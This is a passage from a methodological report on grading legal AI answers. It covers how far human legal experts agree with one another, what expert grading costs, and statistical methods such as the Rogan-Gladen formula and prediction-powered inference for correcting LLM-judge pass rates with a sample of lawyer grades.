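The Japanese experts' comments also suggest that a model can get better at citing the right statutes without getting better at applying them. When the prompt included the relevant statutes along with sample answers, complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 11 of 32 commented essays to 6 of 36. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The numbers are small, but they fit what a lawyer would expect, since a model can be given the right statute and still misapply it.

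Law examiners reward reasoning as well as results. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, studied 79 American students' answers to the same contracts question. Answers tended to get higher grades if they discussed major issues instead of minor ones and if they argued both sides of an issue. Under Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for grading law exams, graders should contact the exam's author if many students take an approach missing from the sample solution. An LLM judge can't do this unless a developer gives it a way to flag such answers.

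### Audits of legal research tools

Commercial legal research tools search a database of legal sources before they answer, which should reduce invented citations. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of such tools by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The audit counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates cover more than invented cases. Because the tools have since changed, these rates are a poor guide to the tools a firm would buy today.

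Vendors also commission expert reviews. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes one by Thomson Reuters, where he is a vice-president. Experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from its own benchmark. The review tests the tool on realistic work, but it isn't an independent audit, and 50 tasks leave a wide margin of error. For example, if attorneys rejected 8 of 50 answers (16%), the true rejection rate could be from about 8% to 29%.

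### One professor and seventeen

*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) is the oldest measurement of how far legal experts agree. The same one-hour contracts question appeared in final exams at 16 US law schools. Each school's professor sent in five answers, and every professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. According to Nagl, 17 professors took part and had no scoring guide. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

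The two figures describe the same professors. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar graders has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 17, the formula gives 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96. The table shows its results for the American professors and for the blind reviewers in *BenGER*.

| Number of graders | US professors, 1968 | German reviewers, *BenGER* |
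|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third graders. The table also helps in interpreting correlations between automatic scores and human grades, because even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with a single grader only at about the square root of that grader's reliability. This limit is √0.58, or 0.76, for one American professor and 0.98 for the whole panel. An LLM judge that correlates at 0.60 with one such professor may therefore correlate with quality at about 0.60 / 0.76, or 0.79. This correction isn't possible for the Colombian expert grades because their reliability is unknown.

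A reliability of 0.96 means that another panel of similar professors would give nearly the same grades, but those grades could still be wrong. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If a panel of 17 professors shares a preference for jargon, its grades can be reliable and still favor answers that use it.

### German graders on the 18-point scale

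In the German study *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), Hufeld had 23 people grade 15 beginners' exam scripts, for a total of 230 grades. The graders had the model solution but no point scheme, and 15 or 16 of them graded each script. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale.

That gap grows with the number of graders, so it overstates how far two of them typically differ. If the grades for a script are roughly normally distributed, a range of 6.47 points among 15 graders implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and two graders then differ by about two points on average. This agrees with Hufeld's estimate that 42% of the grades for a script lie within one point of its average. A two-point difference can still decide whether a script passes. The pass mark is four points, and about one grader in five would fail a script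 whose average grade is 5.

A shared point scheme narrows the spread in grades. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025), two groups graded scripts from a public-law mock exam. Nagl reports a spread of 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it. But graders who follow the same scheme can agree and still miss what makes an answer good, and *JudgmentBench* gives some reason to worry about this.

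### Comparing answers or scoring them

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising US attorneys with a median of ten years' experience evaluated documents both by rubric and by comparing them in pairs. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included analysing a court order, revising a clause in a warrant agreement and writing to a client about a merger.

To compare the two methods without relying on either as the standard, the researchers built quality differences into the documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each document at each of three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt set the level for six qualities together, including precision, completeness and handling of ambiguity. Each attorney used one method per task, either scoring three documents with an expert-written rubric or choosing the better document in each of the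 three possible pairs. The researchers then compared how well each method recovered the intended order.

| | Comparison | Rubric | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that ranked the higher level first (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | – |

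The gap between 0.91 and 0.15 comes partly from pooling, which turns a small advantage per judgment into a large one. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each attorney is right 67% of the time and errs independently, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54%, close to the rubric's figure, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The first row is more relevant to a firm with a single attorney, and there comparison is better than the rubric but far from reliable.

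The rubrics failed mainly because they did not separate documents from different levels, which got the same score in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria. Removing the penalty points made little difference to the attorneys' results. The reliability of two attorneys scoring the same document was only 0.44. This is lower than for the American professors who had no scoring guide in 1968, though the tasks and scales differ too much for a close comparison.

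### Length and constructed quality

The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the document with the higher intended quality was longer, so an attorney who always chose the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. The attorneys picked the longer document only about two-thirds of the time.

Yang and colleagues then had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 pairs again. The excellent document stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer. The share of attorneys' choices that favoured the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers split the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a part *Q* that does not:

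before = 0.5 + Q + L, after = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the advantage is associated with length. Attorneys would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if length were balanced, not much better than the rubric's 54.2%, although the rubric figure covers all pairs of levels and the researchers did not run a balanced test of rubrics. The model also assumes that the rewriting changed only length, but a longer document may contain more useful analysis, in which case part of *L* is real quality. The result does not prove that attorneys are biased, but it makes the advantage of comparison much less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

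Salinas et al. (2026) planned for this problem in their study of law professors, each of whom made about 150 to 200 comparisons. They coded features such as length, structure, confidence of tone and legal references, then tested how much of the professors' preferences those features could explain. Any study that relies on expert preferences should do the same.

Prompting also made all six qualities rise or fall together, whereas real answers are mixed. One may spot every issue but cite an old statute, while another is precise but incomplete. Nagl argues that rubrics capture exactly these differences in which issues an answer covers, and points out that nobody had validated the *JudgmentBench* rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues used automatic graders to test answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. They found a similar advantage for comparison, but did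 not repeat that test with attorneys.

The other objection is that a ranking gives no reasons. If an attorney prefers answer A to answer B on the deposit question without explaining why, the developer can't tell whether B had the wrong deadline or a clumsy opening. Nagl adds that German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and that a candidate's rank depends on the other candidates. Yang and colleagues accept that rubrics may remain useful for diagnosis.

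*JudgmentBench* is good evidence that experts shouldn't trust an untested rubric to rank documents, but only moderate evidence for pairwise comparison itself. It covers work for large US law firms, mostly documents longer than the answer to a client's short question. Even in that setting, the gain in win rate was smallest for the most senior attorneys.

The study also raises a problem for automating the process. GPT-5.4 judged the same tasks, and its order of the three levels correlated with the attorneys' order at 0.38 when it compared documents and 0.20 when it used the rubric. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.61 and 0.24. Both models agreed more with the attorneys when comparing documents, but the larger model agreed less than the smaller one with either method.

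### What it costs to grade everything

Checking an answer properly takes time. Yu and colleagues estimate that an expert may need around 45 minutes to check one answer's citations, legal reasoning and applicability. The Colombian benchmark has 11,055 free-text answers, so grading them all this way would take

11,055 × 45 minutes = 497,475 minutes, or about 8,300 hours

One full round of grading would take one lawyer about 8,300 hours, or more than four and a half years at 1,800 working hours a year. Three independent graders would need nearly 25,000 hours in total. Yang and colleagues valued attorney time at $125 an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those from large law firms. At those rates, a round with one grader would cost between about $1 million and $8.3 million.

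Lighter methods are much cheaper, but they check less.

| Method | Minutes per answer | Hours for 11,055 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full check of citations and reasoning (Yu and colleagues) | 45 | about 8,300 |
| Grade against a professor's solution (LEXam's experts) | 12 | about 2,200 |
| Rubric score (Yang and colleagues) | 4.7 | about 870 |

An attorney who scores a document in under five minutes can't have looked up many citations. The fast methods suit questions about coverage and clarity, but catching a false precedent may take the full 45 minutes. That figure is an estimate, and checking a short answer that cites one statute would take less time.

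Comparison doesn't necessarily take less time either. Comparing all 15 Colombian models on all 737 questions would take 77,385 judgments, or about 2,500 hours at 1.9 minutes each, nearly three times as long as the rubric scores. Comparison would save time only if a developer judged a fraction of those pairs, which could still be enough to produce a ranking.

### How to organise expert grading

The first step is to hide from graders which system or person wrote an answer, because this takes almost no effort. Nagl cites studies showing that grades in the German state exams differ by gender and by the origin of the candidate's name, and that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. German constitutional law permits a second examiner to see the first one's grade, but a developer who wants to measure agreement should hide it, or the graders will appear to agree more than they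 do. Even with names removed, a grader may recognise a model by its headings and bullet points.

Independent graders also finish grading before they discuss the answers, and they have no stake in the result. A vendor's employees have an interest in the score, and the author of a question is too attached to its intended solution.

Several people should grade at least some of the same answers. In the Japanese study, each of the seven experts graded a different subject. Without extra material in the prompt, o3 averaged 51.3 in constitutional law and 10.7 in civil law. The civil-law questions may have been harder or the civil-law expert stricter, and no analysis of these grades can separate the two. A second grader for a few essays in each subject would have helped. Nagl describes professional exams in which graders first mark the same scripts, so that they apply the same standard. They are also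 given hidden scripts with known scores, which reveal whether a grader becomes stricter or more lenient over time.

When two graders disagree widely, a third should read the answer. The University of Passau's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs* describes a test of AI grading in a practice-exam course. One script received 2 points from a human grader and 6, 7 and 8 in other gradings. A professor who reread it put it between 5 and 6 and judged the human grading far too strict. In another script, the human grader had given no credit for correct passages hidden in overlong paragraphs. An evaluation that treated the first human grades as correct would have counted these differences as errors by the AI tools.

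If a professor rereads only the scripts on which a human and an AI tool disagree, this kind of adjudication misses any errors they share. The professor should also reread a random sample of the scripts on which they agree. When both grades are defensible, as with the Thai essays that left out the decisive section, a third reader should record both instead of choosing one, so that an LLM judge isn't marked wrong for giving either.

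Graders also need to know the law of the state in question. The New York landlords sent their statement 20 days after the tenant moved out, and a California lawyer used to that state's 21-day deadline might easily have accepted it as timely. The systems' performance also varies by state. Yu and colleagues found that the same systems did much better on questions about Ohio law than on questions about New York or Minnesota law, so results from one state don't carry over to another.

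## Correcting automatic scores with a sample of expert grades

Few developers can afford to have lawyers grade every answer, but a few hundred grades are often enough to measure an LLM judge's errors and correct its pass rate. The corrected rate estimates what share of a system's answers lawyers would accept, but not which ones, so it doesn't help a firm decide whether to send a particular answer to a client.

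### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction formula

A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can reject good answers or accept bad ones. Two rates describe how often it gets each kind of answer right:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the answers lawyers accept that the judge also accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of the answers lawyers reject that the judge also rejects.

The true rate is the share of a system's answers that the lawyers would accept if they graded all of them. The judge's passes consist of the good answers it recognises and the bad answers it misses, so

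judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

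### A worked example from Korean fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 876 questions about South Korea's fire-safety regulations, each with an official answer from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o compares a system's answer with the official one and gives it a score of 1 or 0. To check GPT-4o as a judge, two co-authors rated its own answers to the questions.

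| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge's sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85, and its specificity is 27.1 / 28.0, or 0.97. The judge passes 62.1% of the answers, about ten points below the humans' 72.0%. The formula corrects 62.1% to 72.0% only because the sensitivity and specificity come from these same answers.

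The formula becomes useful for a system that nobody has graded. If the judge accepts 50% of a second system's answers, the estimate (using the unrounded specificity of 0.968) is

(0.50 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.818 = 0.57

The correction adds ten points for one system and seven for the other, so a developer can't add the same number to every score. For very weak systems, it lowers the score. The judge accepted 6.6% of the answers that Exaone 3.5 2.4B, a small model, wrote without legal documents, and the formula reduces this to about 4%. The judge rarely passes a bad answer, but such a system gives so many of them that the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails.

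The "true rate" depends on who did the grading. The two raters came from a data-science department and were not lawyers, but they had the official answers and the relevant regulations. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88), and Chae and colleagues argue that these materials made legal expertise unnecessary. That is plausible for checking whether an answer matches the agency's, but a fire-safety lawyer might reject an answer that reaches the agency's result for the wrong reason, or accept a defensible answer that departs from it. The 72.0% therefore estimates how often answers agree with the agency's, which may differ from the share a lawyer would approve.

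Lee and colleagues assume that the human graders agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Without such a rule, the true rate for the Thai essays that omitted the decisive section would depend on the examiner, and no formula could determine which examiner's rate to use.

### When error rates differ between systems

The 57% estimate assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. This may be wrong, because in the fire-safety study the judge's false fails occurred mostly when the official answer was short and the system's answer was more specific. A second system that writes fuller answers would probably receive more false fails.

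If the judge's sensitivity for that system is 0.75 instead of 0.85, the same judged rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 65%. If the sensitivity stays at 0.85 but the system's wrong answers are more persuasive, which lowers specificity to 0.85, the true rate is 50%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two systems' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them much less accurate. The paper uses two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence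 interval that excluded zero.

On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models looked similar, and the difference was not statistically significant. But applying the same correction to both models turned a tie into an 8.9-point deficit for Gemma. Developers should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, and treat similar estimates as weak evidence that the true rates are the same.

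### When the denominator is close to zero

The Colombian LLM judge rated as useful only about one in five of the answers that the human team found useful, so its sensitivity was about 0.2. If its specificity was 0.98, the denominator of the correction is 0.18, and a judged rate of 10% is corrected to 44% and a judged rate of 12% to 56%. If its specificity was 0.95, the 10% is corrected to 33%.

Small samples make this much worse. Manrique and colleagues had about 21 human-graded answers per model. At the overall rate of 41.8%, about nine of them would be useful, and the judge would recognise about two. If the judge never passed a bad answer, the formula would correct its overall judged rate of 8.8% to 40%. If it recognised only one of the nine, the corrected rate would be 79%, and if it recognised none, the formula would divide by zero.

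With a judge like this, it is better to report only the human grades. The 323 human grades give a rate of 41.8%, plus or minus about five points.

A lenient judge causes the same problem. In the Polish study by Karp and colleagues, the judge gave high marks to all three failing judgments. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the denominator is again zero and the judged rate is 100% for any system. *The RAT* (2026), a study of question-answering systems that search for documents, added a lenient judge's verdicts to 200 human-graded samples. It concludes that adding many more verdicts from a poorly calibrated judge may not meaningfully reduce the uncertainty.

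Correcting even a fairly good judge this way may not give a more precise estimate than the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction to help, even when the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chat answers, was accurate enough, though the fire-safety judge would be.

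### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data differently. Instead of estimating two error rates, it measures how far the judge's average is from the lawyers' average on a random sample, then adds that difference to the judge's average on the remaining answers:

estimate = judge's rate on the ungraded answers + (lawyers' rate − judge's rate on the graded sample)

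Suppose a system has answered 2,000 legal questions and lawyers grade a random 200 of the answers. The counts below are invented, but their proportions are close to the fire-safety percentages.

| | Lawyers accept | Lawyers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 122 | 2 |
| Judge rejects | 22 | 54 |

The lawyers accept 144 of the 200 answers (72%), and the judge accepts 124 (62%). On the other 1,800 answers, the judge accepts 60%. Adding the 10-point difference between the lawyers and the judge gives an estimated lawyer acceptance rate of 70%.

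A refined version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a useless judge the weight falls to zero and only the lawyers' grades count, so there is no small denominator to inflate the errors. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the result is easy to compute by hand. The lawyers accepted 122 of the 124 answers that the judge passed and 22 of the 76 that it failed. Over all 2,000 answers the judge passed 1,204 and failed 796, so the expected number of acceptable answers is

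1,204 × 122/124 + 796 × 22/76 = 1,415, or 70.8%

The table compares the methods on these counts.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, on the 1,800 ungraded answers | 60.0% | ± 2.3 points |
| Lawyers' 200 grades alone | 72.0% | ± 6.2 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 69.5% | ± 6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70.0% | ± 5.1 |
| PPI++ | 70.8% | ± 4.4 |

The judge alone gives the worst estimate. Its margin of error is the narrowest because it reflects only chance variation in which questions were in the test. The margins for the three corrections also include the uncertainty from having only 200 graded answers.

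Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula in large samples. They also show that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no method can be more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the graded sample comes from a set with a different pass rate, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. In the fire-safety example, the judge's score was 9.9 points too low. Adding 9.9 points to the second system's 50% gives 59.9%, whereas the formula gives 57%, which is correct if the error rates are the same.

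That advantage matters only to a developer who reuses old grades. Since the old error rates often don't hold for a new system, PPI++ with fresh grades for each system is the better default. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Even PPI++ can therefore give a misleading margin when the judge is very poor.

### How much a judge adds to the lawyers' grades

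The gain from prediction-powered inference depends on how closely the automatic score correlates with the lawyers' grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses it as an effective number of grades:

effective grades = graded / (1 − ρ² × (1 − graded / all answers))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the lawyers' grades. In the example ρ² is 0.56, so 200 lawyer grades combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 406 lawyer grades alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

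The method also works with an overlap score instead of a judge, but the gain may be tiny. ROUGE-L on the Swiss headnotes and LeMAJ on real contracts both had a correlation of 0.26 with lawyers' grades. At that level, correcting the automatic scores with 200 expert grades would give an estimate only about as precise as 213 expert grades alone.

Automatic scores may still need correction even when the judge agrees closely with humans. Arawjo simulated comparisons of two equally good systems, where a significance test should report a false difference 5% of the time. When the test used a biased judge's uncorrected verdicts, it reported one about 37% of the time, even though the judge's kappa with humans was 0.81.

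Pradhan and colleagues compared two legal research systems at Bloomberg Law by running significance tests on GPT-4o's grades for 117 queries. They took the majority verdict of ten runs per query, but repetition can't remove a bias toward one system's style. They had a specific reason to check for such a bias, because one system wrote its answers with GPT-4 and the other with an open-source model. Lawyers' grades for a few dozen answers from each system would have allowed a correction.

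For the invented system, a developer could report the result like this: "Lawyers would accept an estimated 70.8% of the answers (95% interval 66.4% to 75.1%). The LLM judge accepted 60.2%. Lawyers graded 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge accepted 2 of the 56 they rejected." The developer should also name the exact judge model and prompt, and give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system.

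### A sampling plan

The questions for expert grading should be chosen at random within groups, such as areas of law. A firm comparing two systems on 1,000 questions from four areas of law could draw 30 questions at random from each area and have lawyers grade both systems' answers, 240 in all. Using the same questions for both systems prevents a difference in difficulty from looking like a difference in quality. If tenancy law makes up half of the 1,000 questions but only a quarter of the sample, the firm has to weight the results so that tenancy law counts for half of the overall score.

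Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system, with 15 as the bare minimum. Thirty grades for one system in one area of law still leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to notice if the judge fails badly on tax law, for example, but not to estimate a pass rate there. At 45 minutes each, full checks of 240 answers would take 180 hours.

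The number of questions matters more than the number of answers. The sample of real cases in *LegalScope* (2026) contained 280 answers from 28 groups of models, but only ten prompts. Lawyers scored citation relevance about five points lower than argument validity on average, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the shared prompts.

Grouping by difficulty is also useful. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) used 15 easy, 15 medium and 14 hard problems to check its grading method.

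The firm should choose which answers experts will grade before anyone looks at the LLM judge's grades. Grading only the answers that look suspicious would overstate the judge's errors. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results don't influence which items people grade, although newer versions relax this assumption.

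The lawyers should grade without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts, the system's name or their colleagues' grades, and the firm should not use the graded sample to develop the judge. In *LegalScope*, the lawyers worked without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. The Korean study of reasoning traces divided seven licensed lawyers into two groups that graded the same material without communicating, so their disagreement can be measured.

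A developer who adjusts the judge's prompt after reading the lawyers' grades needs to test the new prompt on other answers. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small. For this reason, *LegalScope* did not use one lawyer's ratings when working on its rubric.

A corrected pass rate can still hide bad answers that the judge passed, so these should be counted separately. In the invented example, the judge passed 2 of 56 bad answers, but with so few bad answers in the sample, the true share of bad answers it passes could be anywhere from 1% to 12%. The judge passed 124 answers in the sample, including those 2, which suggests that between about 5 and 70 of all 1,204 accepted answers are wrong. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a firm would need lawyers to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

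The share of wrong answers among those the judge accepts also depends on the system being graded, because a weaker system produces more wrong answers that the judge can accept by mistake. In the fire-safety sample, about 1 in 70 of the accepted answers was wrong. When GPT-4o answered without documents, the judge accepted only 24.5% of its answers. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 1 in 10 of those was wrong.

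The developer should repeat the check when the judge model changes, because a new version can be much more lenient, as happened with the Thai essays. The lawyers don't need to grade anything again. The developer can run the new judge on the answers they have already graded and recalculate the correction. But if the developer uses those grades to choose between several judges, the chosen judge has to be checked on a fresh sample of graded answers. New grades are also needed when the system being tested is updated, because it writes different answers, and when the law changes, because the old grades are then out of date.
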